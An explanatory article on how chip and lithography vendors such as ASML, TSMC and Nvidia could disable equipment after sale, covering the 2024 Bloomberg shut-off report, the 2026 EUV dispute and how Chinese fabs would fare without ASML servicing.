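# Remote-disable capabilities held by chip and lithography equipment vendors

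## How AI chips are made and where vendors keep control after a sale

A vendor-held switch is any means by which the seller of a machine or chip can stop it working, or let it stop working, after the sale. The seller might send a shut-down command over a network or decline to renew a maintenance contract. In AI, the relevant products are AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models in data centres, and the machines that make those chips. Very few companies sell either. The best-known case comes from a May 2024 Bloomberg report about a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the South China Morning Post ran under the title *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. ASML is a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

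What control a seller keeps depends on what it supplies, and following a single chip through production is the easiest way to see this.

### From design software to data centre

An Nvidia B200, a chip built for AI data centres, starts as a design file. Nvidia, which owns no chip factory, lays out the circuits with electronic design automation software. Three firms (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) hold 74% of the market for this software, according to Akimitsu (2026), a study in *Artificial Intelligence* of market concentration along the AI supply chain. Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI chips. Design software usually comes on time-limited licences, which give its vendors some control, but only over future designs.

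The file then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) stresses that the know-how for running one at a profitable yield is just as hard to copy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication.

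Inside the fab, machines build the chip in layers by repeating a cycle described in ASML's primer *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023). One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A lithography machine prints a pattern in the resist. Etching then opens channels along the pattern, and a beam of ions may then adjust how well the silicon conducts. A chip has dozens of layers, and making one takes thousands of steps and can take more than three months. According to Akimitsu, five companies sell about 70% of the equipment. ASML dominates lithography, and the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research are large suppliers of deposition and etching machines.

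Lithography is printing with light. The light picks up a pattern from a plate called a reticle, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the resist. A standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a factor that engineers lower with better processes. A finer pattern needs a shorter wavelength or a larger NA.

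An immersion DUV machine uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keeps a film of water between the last lens and the wafer. The water allows a numerical aperture of 1.35, compared with a limit of 1 in air, and the machine can print features of about 38 nanometres. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon both make such machines. ASML calls them the workhorses of the industry and says its latest models process more than 6,000 wafers a day.

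An EUV machine uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which no conventional lamp or laser produces. The machine makes the light by firing droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second and hitting each one with two laser pulses. The first pulse flattens the droplet and the second turns it into glowing plasma. This happens 50,000 times a second. The numerical aperture is 0.33, smaller than in an immersion DUV machine, but the wavelength is so much shorter that wavelength divided by aperture falls from about 143 nanometres to 41. ASML states the resolution as 13 nanometres. It is the only company that makes these machines, which took 17 years and more than €6 billion of research.

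Fabs print an advanced chip's most intricate layers with EUV machines and the rest with DUV machines, so a fab that loses either type cannot finish the chip. No alternative to ASML's EUV machines exists for chips at five nanometres and below (the figure is a label for a manufacturing generation), according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made seven-nanometre chips without EUV by using DUV machines to print several patterns in turn on the same wafer, but this method costs more and spoils more chips.

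Export controls bar ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and the remote shut-off in the Bloomberg report applies to EUV machines. A switch aimed at Chinese fabs would have to work on immersion DUV machines, which is a different and much less documented proposition. (The US government told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it.)

The finished piece of silicon, called a logic die, still needs high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory dies, to become an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of this memory. TSMC then sets the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon that wires them together, a form of packaging it calls CoWoS. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this step at 90%. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai or Wistron build the packaged chips into servers (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic,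 Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026), which go to data centres. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Market power at one of these steps does not always bring control after the sale. SK Hynix could hurt Nvidia by refusing to sell it more memory, but it has no way to reach a memory stack already installed in a customer's server. A vendor can disable a product after delivery only if the product still depends on software the vendor controls, a permission that expires, or staff and parts from the vendor that it cannot run for long without. ASML's machines and Nvidia's chips both have some of these dependencies.

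### Firmware, drivers and signed code

Firmware is low-level software stored on a device. It starts the device and controls its hardware, including clock speed and power. An AI chip with missing or broken firmware will not start.

A driver is software on the host computer that passes work to the chip from other programs, such as those used to train AI models. Vendors often release new drivers to fix faults and support new features, but an installed driver normally keeps working without any contact with the vendor.

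Signed code carries a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The chip stores the matching public key, uses it to check the firmware at each start, and runs only firmware the maker has signed. This check, called secure boot, is normally meant to keep out attackers, but it also prevents customers from replacing the firmware with their own.

Secure boot ensures that only the vendor can change a chip's firmware, but it does not by itself let the vendor stop the chip. A chip with valid firmware passes the check at every startup, even if the vendor no longer wants the owner to use it. To stop the chip, the vendor would have to get new firmware onto it, or have shipped it with firmware that requires periodic renewal.

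### Three forms of vendor-held switch

The forms differ in what the vendor has to do, in whether a connection is necessary, and in speed.

| Form | What the vendor does | Must the customer be online? | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote shut-off | Sends a command that stops the machine | Yes, when the command arrives | Seconds to minutes |
| Licence expiry | Declines to renew a time-limited or use-limited permission | Only to fetch a renewal, and a file carried in by hand may do | When the current licence runs out: days to months, by its terms |
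| Service withdrawal | Stops supplying engineers, spare parts and software updates | No | Weeks to months, as parts wear and settings drift |

Most people picture remote shut-off when they hear of a kill switch. The vendor needs a working link to the machine, and software on the machine has to accept the command as genuine and act on it. The machine keeps running unless it receives the command, so a customer who expects a shut-off can prevent it by unplugging the network cable first.

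A machine with an expiring licence stops, or loses some functions, unless the licence is renewed, and disconnecting it from the network only guarantees that no renewal arrives. The vendor or a regulator can therefore stop the machine by doing nothing, but they can't choose when, because the length of the licence fixes the delay. If a customer received a 90-day licence yesterday, a decision to stop today takes effect in 89 days. Shorter licences would act faster but need more renewals, which would create more chances to halt an innocent customer by mistake. Researchers have proposed a version for AI chips, called offline licensing, in which a chip does a fixed amount of work per signed licence and then waits for another. Most commercial licences are much milder, and a customer whose licence lapses may lose only some features or the right to updates.

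A vendor can disable some machines without special code by withdrawing service, because they are too delicate to keep working without maintenance. Gilli and colleagues describe EUV machines with tolerances often smaller than an atom, where a small deviation in temperature, vibration or alignment spoils the output. Evertiq's article *ASML*, on the Bloomberg report, argued that the remote command might be unnecessary in a war because the machines depend on many technicians, who would probably leave. Servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had brought in €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion of sales in 2025.

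AI chips depend much less on vendor servicing. A processor has few parts that need a visiting engineer, and a data centre can replace a failed processor with a spare. Withdrawing service therefore disrupts a fab much more than a data centre, while a licence could in principle work on both.

An ordinary export ban falls outside all three forms because it stops future sales but leaves products already sold running. But governments can also write a ban to cover parts, repairs and software support, which makes it a service withdrawal.

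### Installed stock and flow

A remote-disable switch on chipmaking machines can reduce an actor's flow, the number of new AI chips it receives in a given period, but does not affect its installed stock, the AI chips it already has running. Only a switch on the chips themselves, through their firmware, drivers or licences, can reduce that stock.

A government that wanted to halt a rival's training run this week could not do so by stopping every lithography machine in the rival's fabs, because the run uses chips that have already left the fab. New chips would also keep arriving for some months, made from dies that were past lithography when the machines stopped. Epoch AI estimates that, for leading AI chips, TSMC fabricates the logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before.

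Over a longer period, the supply of new chips matters a great deal because most of the capacity in use is recent. The world's AI chips had a combined capacity equal to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used model from 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI also estimates that the global stock tripled during 2025. If so, about two thirds of the capacity running at the end of that year had been added during it. A rival cut off from new chips would keep the ones it had but fall behind quickly if others kept buying.

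Foreign vendors' control also depends on whose chips a rival uses. Nvidia's chips run on Nvidia's firmware and drivers. Huawei's Ascend chips do not, and foreign vendors can affect them only through the fabs that make them, which means through the supply of new chips. A rival that rents computing power from an American cloud company is in the weakest position, because the data centre's owner can close its account.

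### Why strategists ask about it

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to withhold. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) contrast them with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy and share. Chips are physical, countable and hard to hide at scale, and their supply chain is very concentrated. Sastry, Heim and colleagues list remote enforcement through hardware among the policies that computing power makes possible, though they disagree among themselves about which of these policies are desirable. They also warn that such controls give customers a reason to evade them or build their own supply.

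Interest also comes from people who think one side's lead in AI could threaten the other's survival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before it succeeded. They reason that a rival that kept control of the AI could dominate everyone else, while one that lost control would put everyone in danger. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

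Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage as a series of escalating steps. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data, model weights or chip fabs, and hackers quietly degrade a training run or make its chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then physical attacks on data centres, then wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because they consider the earlier steps fairly easy. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building data centres underground, since these would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars each and remain vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

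The argument depends heavily on the lower rungs working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the question of how vulnerable a large, well-funded and perhaps state-backed project would be to cyberattack. The paper argues that if such projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

A vendor-held switch is attractive because the vendor already has software in the equipment or engineers on site, so disabling it requires neither a break-in nor bombing. In theory, the switch could stop a rival's AI programme much as a severe attack would, but with far less escalation.

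Vendor-held off-switches are an imperfect fit for the theory in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where the threat of sabotage is mutual and a state that has fallen behind can use it against the leader. Nvidia is American, ASML is Dutch, and China sells the United States nothing comparable in chips or lithography, so the switches would mostly serve the side that is already ahead. China's leverage lies in materials such as gallium, of which it produces about 99% of the world's primary supply on Akimitsu's figures, but withholding gallium does not turn off a machine that already works. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats mutual sabotage as one possible future among several, holds that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* does mention off-switches controlled jointly by several states as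 one way to steady the standoff, but neither Nvidia's firmware nor ASML's service contracts give a rival state any say in whether equipment is disabled.

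## The 2024 reports that ASML and TSMC could disable machines in Taiwan

Almost all public information about a remote shut-off for chipmaking machines comes from one Bloomberg story. It was published on 21 May 2024, the day after the inauguration of Taiwan's president Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing had called an "instigator of war". Bloomberg Law ran it as *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), and the South African site TechCentral carried the full text. Other outlets retold it within days, and some added details that Bloomberg had not reported.

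### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg's reporters relied on at least four people, all anonymous, and the number behind each claim varies.

| Claim | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|
| ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the most advanced machines if China invades | "People familiar with the matter", no number |
| US officials privately raised the danger with Dutch and Taiwanese officials | Two people |
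| ASML assured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely | Two other people |
| The Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion to assess the risks | The same two |
| ASML can force a shut-off remotely, as part of regular servicing and updates | "The people", no number |
| EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts | "The people", no number |
| The shut-off applies to EUV machines | No source given |
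| Some customers do part of the routine maintenance under joint service contracts, which let clients like TSMC into their own machines' systems | No source given |

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US departments of defence and commerce did not reply.

The best-supported claim about the shut-off is that ASML told officials it could disable the machines, since two people described this assurance and tied it to a particular meeting. Their accounts don't establish that ASML can actually do so, and the company had reason to sound confident because the Dutch government decides what it may export. Still, misleading its own government about a possible war would have been a large risk for a small gain. ASML probably has some means of stopping an EUV machine remotely, but its reliability is unknown.

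There is much less evidence about TSMC. Bloomberg credited both companies with "ways to disable" the machines but described no method for TSMC. The closest thing to one is the joint service contracts. A company that can access its own machine's system can presumably stop the machine, and its on-site staff could also wipe settings or remove parts. An owner disabling its own equipment this way needs neither the vendor nor a remote link. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024) added that TSMC had given "the same assurances" as ASML, a claim that Bloomberg did not report.

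The claim about spare parts refers to withdrawing service, which would work even if there were no remote shut-off. The next section covers how quickly a machine fails without parts.

Bloomberg described the mechanism in one vague sentence, saying that the machines need regular servicing and updates and that "as part of that" ASML can force a shut-off. The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) described this as a software update, applied during maintenance, that forces the machine to stop. Bloomberg's wording could also mean that the connection ASML uses for servicing can carry a stop command. The Register cautioned that it wasn't clear how ASML could disable equipment in a Taiwanese factory. DatacenterDynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* reported that ASML had installed a switch in a machine it sold to TSMC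 and that ASML had run the invasion simulations. Bloomberg, however, attributed the simulations to the Netherlands and reported no new installation.

### Mark Liu's remark

Bloomberg ended its May 2024 story with a remark by Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order. Liu had told CNN that nobody could control TSMC by force, because an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". He made the remark on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022), broadcast on 31 July 2022, and Fortune (2023) also dates it to 2022. Bloomberg placed the interview in September, implying 2023.

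Bloomberg left out Liu's reason. He told CNN that a TSMC factory depends on real-time contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and "engineering software diagnosis". He was describing a factory that would stop because outsiders no longer supplied and supported it, which supports the claim about service withdrawal but not the case for a remote shut-off. The mention of software diagnosis comes closest, but it implies only that foreign suppliers help TSMC find faults in its equipment, not that they can stop it.

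Asked whether TSMC's importance made Taiwan safer or more of a target, Liu said that an attacker would gain nothing and that the loss of TSMC's chips would cause turmoil in China as well, so people would "think twice". This kind of deterrence works only if Beijing hears about it, and the same is true of the shut-off. An official who wanted to discourage an invasion therefore had a reason to tell Bloomberg about the shut-off whether or not it was reliable. Bloomberg did not identify which governments or companies its sources belonged to.

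A little on-the-record evidence suggests that ASML had considered such a crisis before the story appeared. Fortune looked at five of TSMC's key suppliers in December 2023 and found that only ASML mentioned "scenario planning" for geopolitical risks in its financial statements. ASML declined to elaborate.

### How ASML reaches its machines

ASML's website, as quoted by TNW (2024), says that embedded software "steers and controls" all of its lithography systems and runs to millions of lines of code. ASML could include a stop command in that software. TNW's reporter thought it "not unlikely" that the company had done so, which is a reasonable guess. Getting a command to a machine inside a customer's factory would be harder, but ASML's descriptions of its ordinary service work give some indication of how it might be done.

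According to ASML's *Customer support*, about 10,000 employees look after thousands of systems around the clock. A stopped machine can cost the customer thousands of euros per minute, so ASML's staff try to find faults before they halt production. Monitoring software identifies underperforming machines, and diagnostic and predictive methods then help ASML schedule repairs and upgrades around the customer's production plans. ASML keeps parts close to its customers, which lets it fill more than 99% of requests for them within 24 hours. Engineers work on the machines in person in the clean room.

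Some of this happens remotely. ASML tells job applicants that its support engineers provide services on and off site every day. A job advertisement on the Dutch site Techniekwerkt.nl, *Global support center engineer*, describes a team that gives "remote diagnostic support" to ASML's own support organisation and visits customers only in some cases. That team supports YieldStar, a line of measuring tools, so the advertisement is evidence of how ASML works in general but does not show what its engineers can do to an EUV machine.

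Customers can download documentation and software tools from ASML's secure portal, CustomerNet. ASML's support page does not state whether ASML sends new control software to a lithography machine over a network or an engineer installs it in the fab. This matters for a shut-off that relies on an update, because if a person has to install it on site, someone in the fab must either cooperate or not know what the update does.

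Two years after the Bloomberg story, Shilov (2026) reported in the Tom's Hardware article *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* that ASML had described its EUV machines as communicating with it continuously. This is the most direct evidence of a live connection. If the description is accurate, ASML normally has a working link to each machine, but it might not be able to send commands over that link. A fab could send its machines' data to ASML through a one-way gateway, or open a connection for ASML's engineers only when its own staff approve. ASML also says that it can't access its customers' proprietary data, as Bloomberg noted, which suggests that it does not have unrestricted access to TSMC's systems.

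Local people also do much of the maintenance. ASML has a training centre in Taoyuan, Taiwan, where customers' engineers learn to troubleshoot and maintain the machines. An ASML advertisement for an EUV support job includes among the duties making sure that "fab teams" can carry out maintenance "independently of external support". It isn't clear whether these teams belong to ASML or to the customer. Either way, an invader who captured a fab might find people nearby who knew how to run the machines, if they had not left and were willing or could be forced to help.

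### What nobody has established

ASML's support page does not mention a shut-off. This is weak evidence against one, since a company would be unlikely to advertise it to customers. Bloomberg's one sentence is therefore the only description of the mechanism, and at least four practical questions about it have no public answer.

Bloomberg's wording fits several ways of stopping a machine. ASML might send a stop command over the service connection, which would be a remote shut-off in the strict sense. It might put the stop into a software update. Or the machine's software might contain a timer that halts it unless ASML renews a permission, which would be licence expiry. The first design needs a working connection when ASML sends the command, and the second needs the update to be on the machine in time. The timer needs neither, but TSMC would have to accept it in peacetime too, and its output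 would depend on ASML never missing a renewal.

An invasion could cut Taiwan's undersea cables or power supply before ASML ordered a shut-off. If the shut-off depends on a connection, ASML would have to act before it was certain that an invasion was coming, and acting on a false alarm would halt much of the world's supply of advanced chips. A shut-off that worked offline would allow more time to decide, but no source describes one.

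**Reversibility.** Bloomberg wrote of a shut-off and of disabling machines. The Register's headline used "brick", slang for making a device permanently useless, but nothing in Bloomberg's text supports that. A software lock that ASML could lift later would do less harm if used by mistake, but it would leave an invader with an intact machine and time to look for a way around the lock. A command that damaged the optics would be more final. However, the machines cost more than €200 million each, and TSMC seems unlikely to agree to keep such a command in its fabs, so a reversible lock seems more likely.

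Bloomberg did not report a test of the remote shut-off on an actual machine, and the Dutch simulations were of an invasion. ASML could try a shut-off on a machine in its own factory without telling anyone. A trial at TSMC would take a machine out of production, at the cost per minute that ASML quotes. Even a successful trial on one machine would not prove that ASML could stop them all within a few hours. By May 2024, ASML had shipped more than 200 EUV machines, and TSMC had bought more of them than any other chipmaker.

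Without these answers, any estimate of how well the shut-off would work in a war is mostly guesswork. Bloomberg's text is compatible with both an optimistic and a pessimistic case. In the optimistic case, ASML has rehearsed a command that it can send to every machine in minutes. In the pessimistic case, ASML's engineers can stop a machine during a normal service session with TSMC's help, and someone described this to officials as remote disablement.

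### Machines in Taiwan and machines in China

The arrangement Bloomberg described is meant to deny an invader the use of captured Taiwanese fabs. If it worked perfectly, the EUV machines China captured would not run. China's existing fabs would keep running, because they have no EUV machines for ASML to disable. The Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, before ASML had shipped any there.

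Those fabs rely on immersion DUV machines instead. Bloomberg cited a 2023 Huawei phone whose chips were made with older ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers.

Later reports in NL Times and DatacenterDynamics covered only EUV machines, and no public source describes a remote shut-off for the older DUV machines in Chinese fabs. In November 2025, the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur (2025) questioned ASML about sales to Chinese companies with links to the defence industry. ASML replied that the machines it supplies to Chinese chipmakers are old technology that cannot make the most advanced chips. It added that it exports only products that are licensed or need no licence, but did not suggest that it could switch anything off.

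That silence is weak evidence that ASML cannot shut down DUV machines remotely. Nieuwsuur had not asked about remote control, and ASML would have a strong commercial reason to keep quiet about a DUV shut-off if it had one, since Chinese customers would hesitate to buy a machine that a foreign company could stop. A DUV shut-off is also technically plausible, because ASML writes the control software for these machines too and the same support organisation looks after them. It may exist, but no published evidence shows that it does, and a plan for halting Chinese chip production should not rely on it.

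In 2024 the United States was publicly pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from maintaining machines that Chinese customers already had, as NL Times noted in its article on the Bloomberg story. Withdrawing service is slower than a remote shutdown, but it could apply to DUV machines and requires no hidden command.

### The June 2026 dispute

Bloomberg reported on 19 June 2026 that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. Gore-Langton (2026) describes the affair in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, for DutchNews.

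ASML denied the claim the same day, telling Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). ASML also argued that it would be close to impossible for anyone to move a machine, let alone run it, without the company finding out. The machines are about the size of a school bus, weigh some 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, and ASML builds them in small numbers.

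The US has published no evidence. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions about whether it had any. Senior officials, speaking anonymously, said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith and mentioned exports of EUV-related equipment, which ASML also denies. They would not show Bloomberg what they had because they considered it too sensitive. Gore-Langton notes that the US had voiced similar suspicions before, also without evidence.

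Hoogeveen, a Dutch member of parliament, put written questions to the government. In an internal foreign ministry note, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), the civil servants who prepared the reply described the Bloomberg story as sharing rumours ("geruchten"). The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, answered on 10 July in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026). He wrote that the authorities step in when they see grounds for enforcement, and that there were none at that point. He would not say in public whether Washington had shared any information. He agreed with Hoogeveen that unproven allegations or foreign pressure should not influence Dutch export controls.

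ASML has a strong case that it can keep track of complete machines. It has sold a few hundred of them to a handful of companies, and a missing one would be obvious on the customer's production line. Moving a machine is a substantial project, for which ASML offers customers planning, engineers and rented tooling. If the machines communicate with ASML continuously, it would also notice when one stopped, but it would learn only that the machine was no longer connected. To find out where the machine was, ASML would have to send someone to look or rely on what the customer said.

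Parts are harder to track than a 180-tonne machine because they are much easier to hide and ASML ships them every day from warehouses around the world. ASML's denial covers equipment specially designed for EUV machines, so it does not rule out shipments of parts that other kinds of machine might also use. ASML does send general-purpose parts to China. When Nieuwsuur showed it a list of five shipments from 2024, the company described the contents as older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence. None of this suggests that ASML broke the rules, but its arguments about size and weight do not apply to parts.

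If an EUV machine were running in China without ASML's help, the 2024 claim that these machines quickly fail without the company's parts would be wrong, or at least overstated. If the claim is right, the American suspicion makes sense only if ASML, or someone with access to its parts, was secretly keeping the machine running. The anonymous officials' remark about good faith hints at this, but without evidence for it, ASML's account is more believable.

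An EUV machine in China would also have been the only machine there that ASML could target with the shut-off Bloomberg described in 2024. Gore-Langton doesn't mention anyone asking ASML to use it, though someone may have asked in private. But anyone who had smuggled in such a machine would surely have kept it off any network ASML could reach, and an army that captured a fab in Taiwan could likewise disconnect every machine still running when it arrived.

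## What happens to a fab when the toolmaker stops servicing it

Disconnecting a lithography machine from the network protects it from remote commands, but it still uses up parts and drifts out of adjustment as it runs. ASML's engineers do much of the maintenance. If they stopped coming, the machine would run until it developed a fault that nobody left in the fab could fix. Some experts expect unserviced machines to stop working within a year, while ASML's chief executive expects other technicians to take over the servicing immediately.

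The disagreement matters most for the immersion DUV machines in Chinese fabs, because no one has publicly described a way for the vendor to disable them other than withdrawing service. China relies on just 343 DUV machines to make its advanced chips, according to *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026).

### What servicing involves, and what a customer can take over

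ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition machines, keep full-time staff in their customers' fabs. These engineers do preventive maintenance, recalibrate the machines and swap parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026), an analysis of a US bill that would restrict such work in China. An immersion DUV machine also needs specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute.

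Labour is the easiest part of a toolmaker's service for a Chinese fab to replace. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers in China instead of sending them from the Netherlands or Japan, and toolmakers commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. ChinaTalk expects these workers to stay when their employers leave and keep fixing the same machines for higher pay. Some specialised jobs still need specialists from abroad. ASML engineers who stayed would also lose the help of colleagues in the Netherlands with unfamiliar faults, and that loss would probably matter more as the machines aged.

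**Calibration** is harder. Each layer of a chip has to line up with the layers beneath it, and the accuracy of this alignment is called overlay. In an immersion DUV machine, two wafer stages (moving tables that carry the wafers) pass under the lens with sub-nanometre accuracy while the machine processes about 330 wafers an hour. Chinese fabs need particularly good overlay for their advanced chips because they print several patterns on one layer, and each exposure adds a little misalignment. Asia Times reports that removing a stage without factory calibration can destroy an alignment that field engineers cannot easily restore, and that fixing some of the resulting problems requires vendor-level software keys.

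A story from October 2025 illustrates the danger, if it is true. TrendForce (2025), the news service of a Taiwanese market research firm, relayed a claim in The National Interest that Chinese engineers had damaged a DUV machine while taking it apart to study it, and had to ask ASML for help. The claim rests on anonymous sources. Even if confirmed, it would be little evidence about routine repairs, because dismantling a whole machine to learn how it works is a much bigger job than replacing a worn part.

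**The light source** wears out and needs regular replacement. An immersion DUV machine gets its 193-nanometre light from an excimer laser, which produces ultraviolet pulses from a gas mixture. Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan dominate the supply of these lasers. According to ChinaTalk, China's own supplier, Beijing RSLaser, could replace them, but The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* gives reason to doubt this. RSLaser has supplied light sources for older machines, and the difficult part is making one that runs very stably at high power. A weaker or less steady laser might keep an immersion machine running, but more slowly and with more spoiled wafers.

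Optics are probably the hardest component to replace. The German company Zeiss makes the lenses for ASML's machines. According to The Next Web, Chinese developers are using Zeiss lenses in their own rival machine, which suggests that no good domestic lens is available. A lens can last for many years, though, so a fab might not need a new one soon.

**Software** already installed on a machine keeps running after ASML stops servicing it, unless ASML has built in a timer to disable it. The fab would lose updates, downloads from ASML's customer portal and perhaps the keys needed for deeper repairs. US rules from December 2024 already restrict software that would help convert DUV machines for multiple patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres cite reports that Chinese engineers have kept building their own tools for that purpose.

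The fab also needs another source for the tens of thousands of other parts. Chinese fabs have some practice at finding these without ASML, because export rules let the company do basic maintenance on their advanced machines but not upgrades that would improve performance much. According to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, fabs including SMIC's have bought second-hand wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control subsystems, some of them from machines dismantled abroad. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install and calibrate the parts.

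If that report is right, outsiders can already do some of the work that Asia Times considers nearly impossible without the manufacturer. But they have been doing it on machines that ASML still maintains. If a second-hand stage causes trouble, the fab can ask ASML to fix at least the machine's basic functions. Nobody has shown that these outsiders could keep a whole fleet accurate for years without ASML.

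### The opposing estimates

ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the affected machines would be inoperable within a year of losing service. It does not name the experts or give a calculation. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* had earlier said that ASML's advanced DUV machines in China might become inoperable the following year. Fedasiuk and Torres, who want a service ban, give no date and make the safer claim that China's existing machines could run indefinitely if ASML kept maintaining them.

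ChinaTalk takes a view in between. It expects Chinese fabs to find the labour but to struggle most with parts, where "no one has an understanding of how it will play out". Unauthorised suppliers are common in the chip industry, often because someone has leaked a part's design. A ban on servicing by ASML might also stop Cymer and Gigaphoton from delivering lasers to the same fab, depending on how governments interpreted and enforced it. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, so a fab could replace foreign ones over time, with some loss of speed. China has no comparable replacement for ASML's machines, so if those failed, its advanced chipmaking could stop for some years.

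Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argued the opposite in November 2026, guaranteeing that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, someone would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. He said this had already happened with other toolmakers' machines, and that the fabs using them had kept running normally without the manufacturer's service. He was speaking alongside Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, at an event held by the American news company Semafor. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) reported the exchange for the Chinese news site Guancha.

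Fouquet's other argument concerned control. ASML knows what condition a machine is in while it services it, and would lose that knowledge if it stopped. *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 快科技, adds that fabs that learned to maintain their own machines would keep the skill even if the policy later changed. Withdrawing service would then be less useful as a threat to hold in reserve. It would also end the usual access that ASML's staff and software have to the machines, so a government that forced the withdrawal would probably lose any chance of shutting them down remotely.

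As ASML's chief executive, Fouquet has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, because saying that a ban would cripple Chinese fabs would strengthen the case for one. Customers in China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's net sales in 2025 and roughly 16% in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext for the latter figure. Maintenance brings in steady revenue even when sales of new machines fall.

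ASML has also made an argument that seems to conflict with his. PhoneArena's *CEO of chip company reveals how far behind China's chip making capabilities* gives the company's reason for continuing repairs in China: Chinese firms that did the work themselves could learn sensitive details and use them to build copies. Both claims may be true, but if Chinese technicians still have much to learn from repairing the machines, they are unlikely to replace ASML's engineers overnight without some loss of quality.

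His claim gets some support from ASML's 2025 annual report, in which the company warns investors that customers "may perform more of these services themselves" or find other suppliers. The warning covers customers everywhere and gives no timescale, but it suggests that ASML thinks it technically possible for others to do at least some of the servicing.

Fouquet is probably right about routine labour, and right that Chinese fabs would not all stop at once. He offered no evidence about high-power lasers, lenses or the keys for recalibration, which a fab would find hardest to get elsewhere. The experts' one-year figure holds only if replacement parts actually stop arriving, an assumption they may not have stated.

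### What happened to Fujian Jinhua, YMTC and SMIC

Governments have cut Chinese fabs off from American toolmakers twice, with very different results.

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company with a new memory-chip fab that had cost more than $5 billion and was close to mass production. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days. UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker developing Jinhua's manufacturing process, also suspended its work. Newspapers reported in early 2019 that the fab would halt production that March for lack of supplies. Jinhua remained on the list and did not become a significant memory maker in the years that followed, although a US court acquitted it of economic espionage in 2024.

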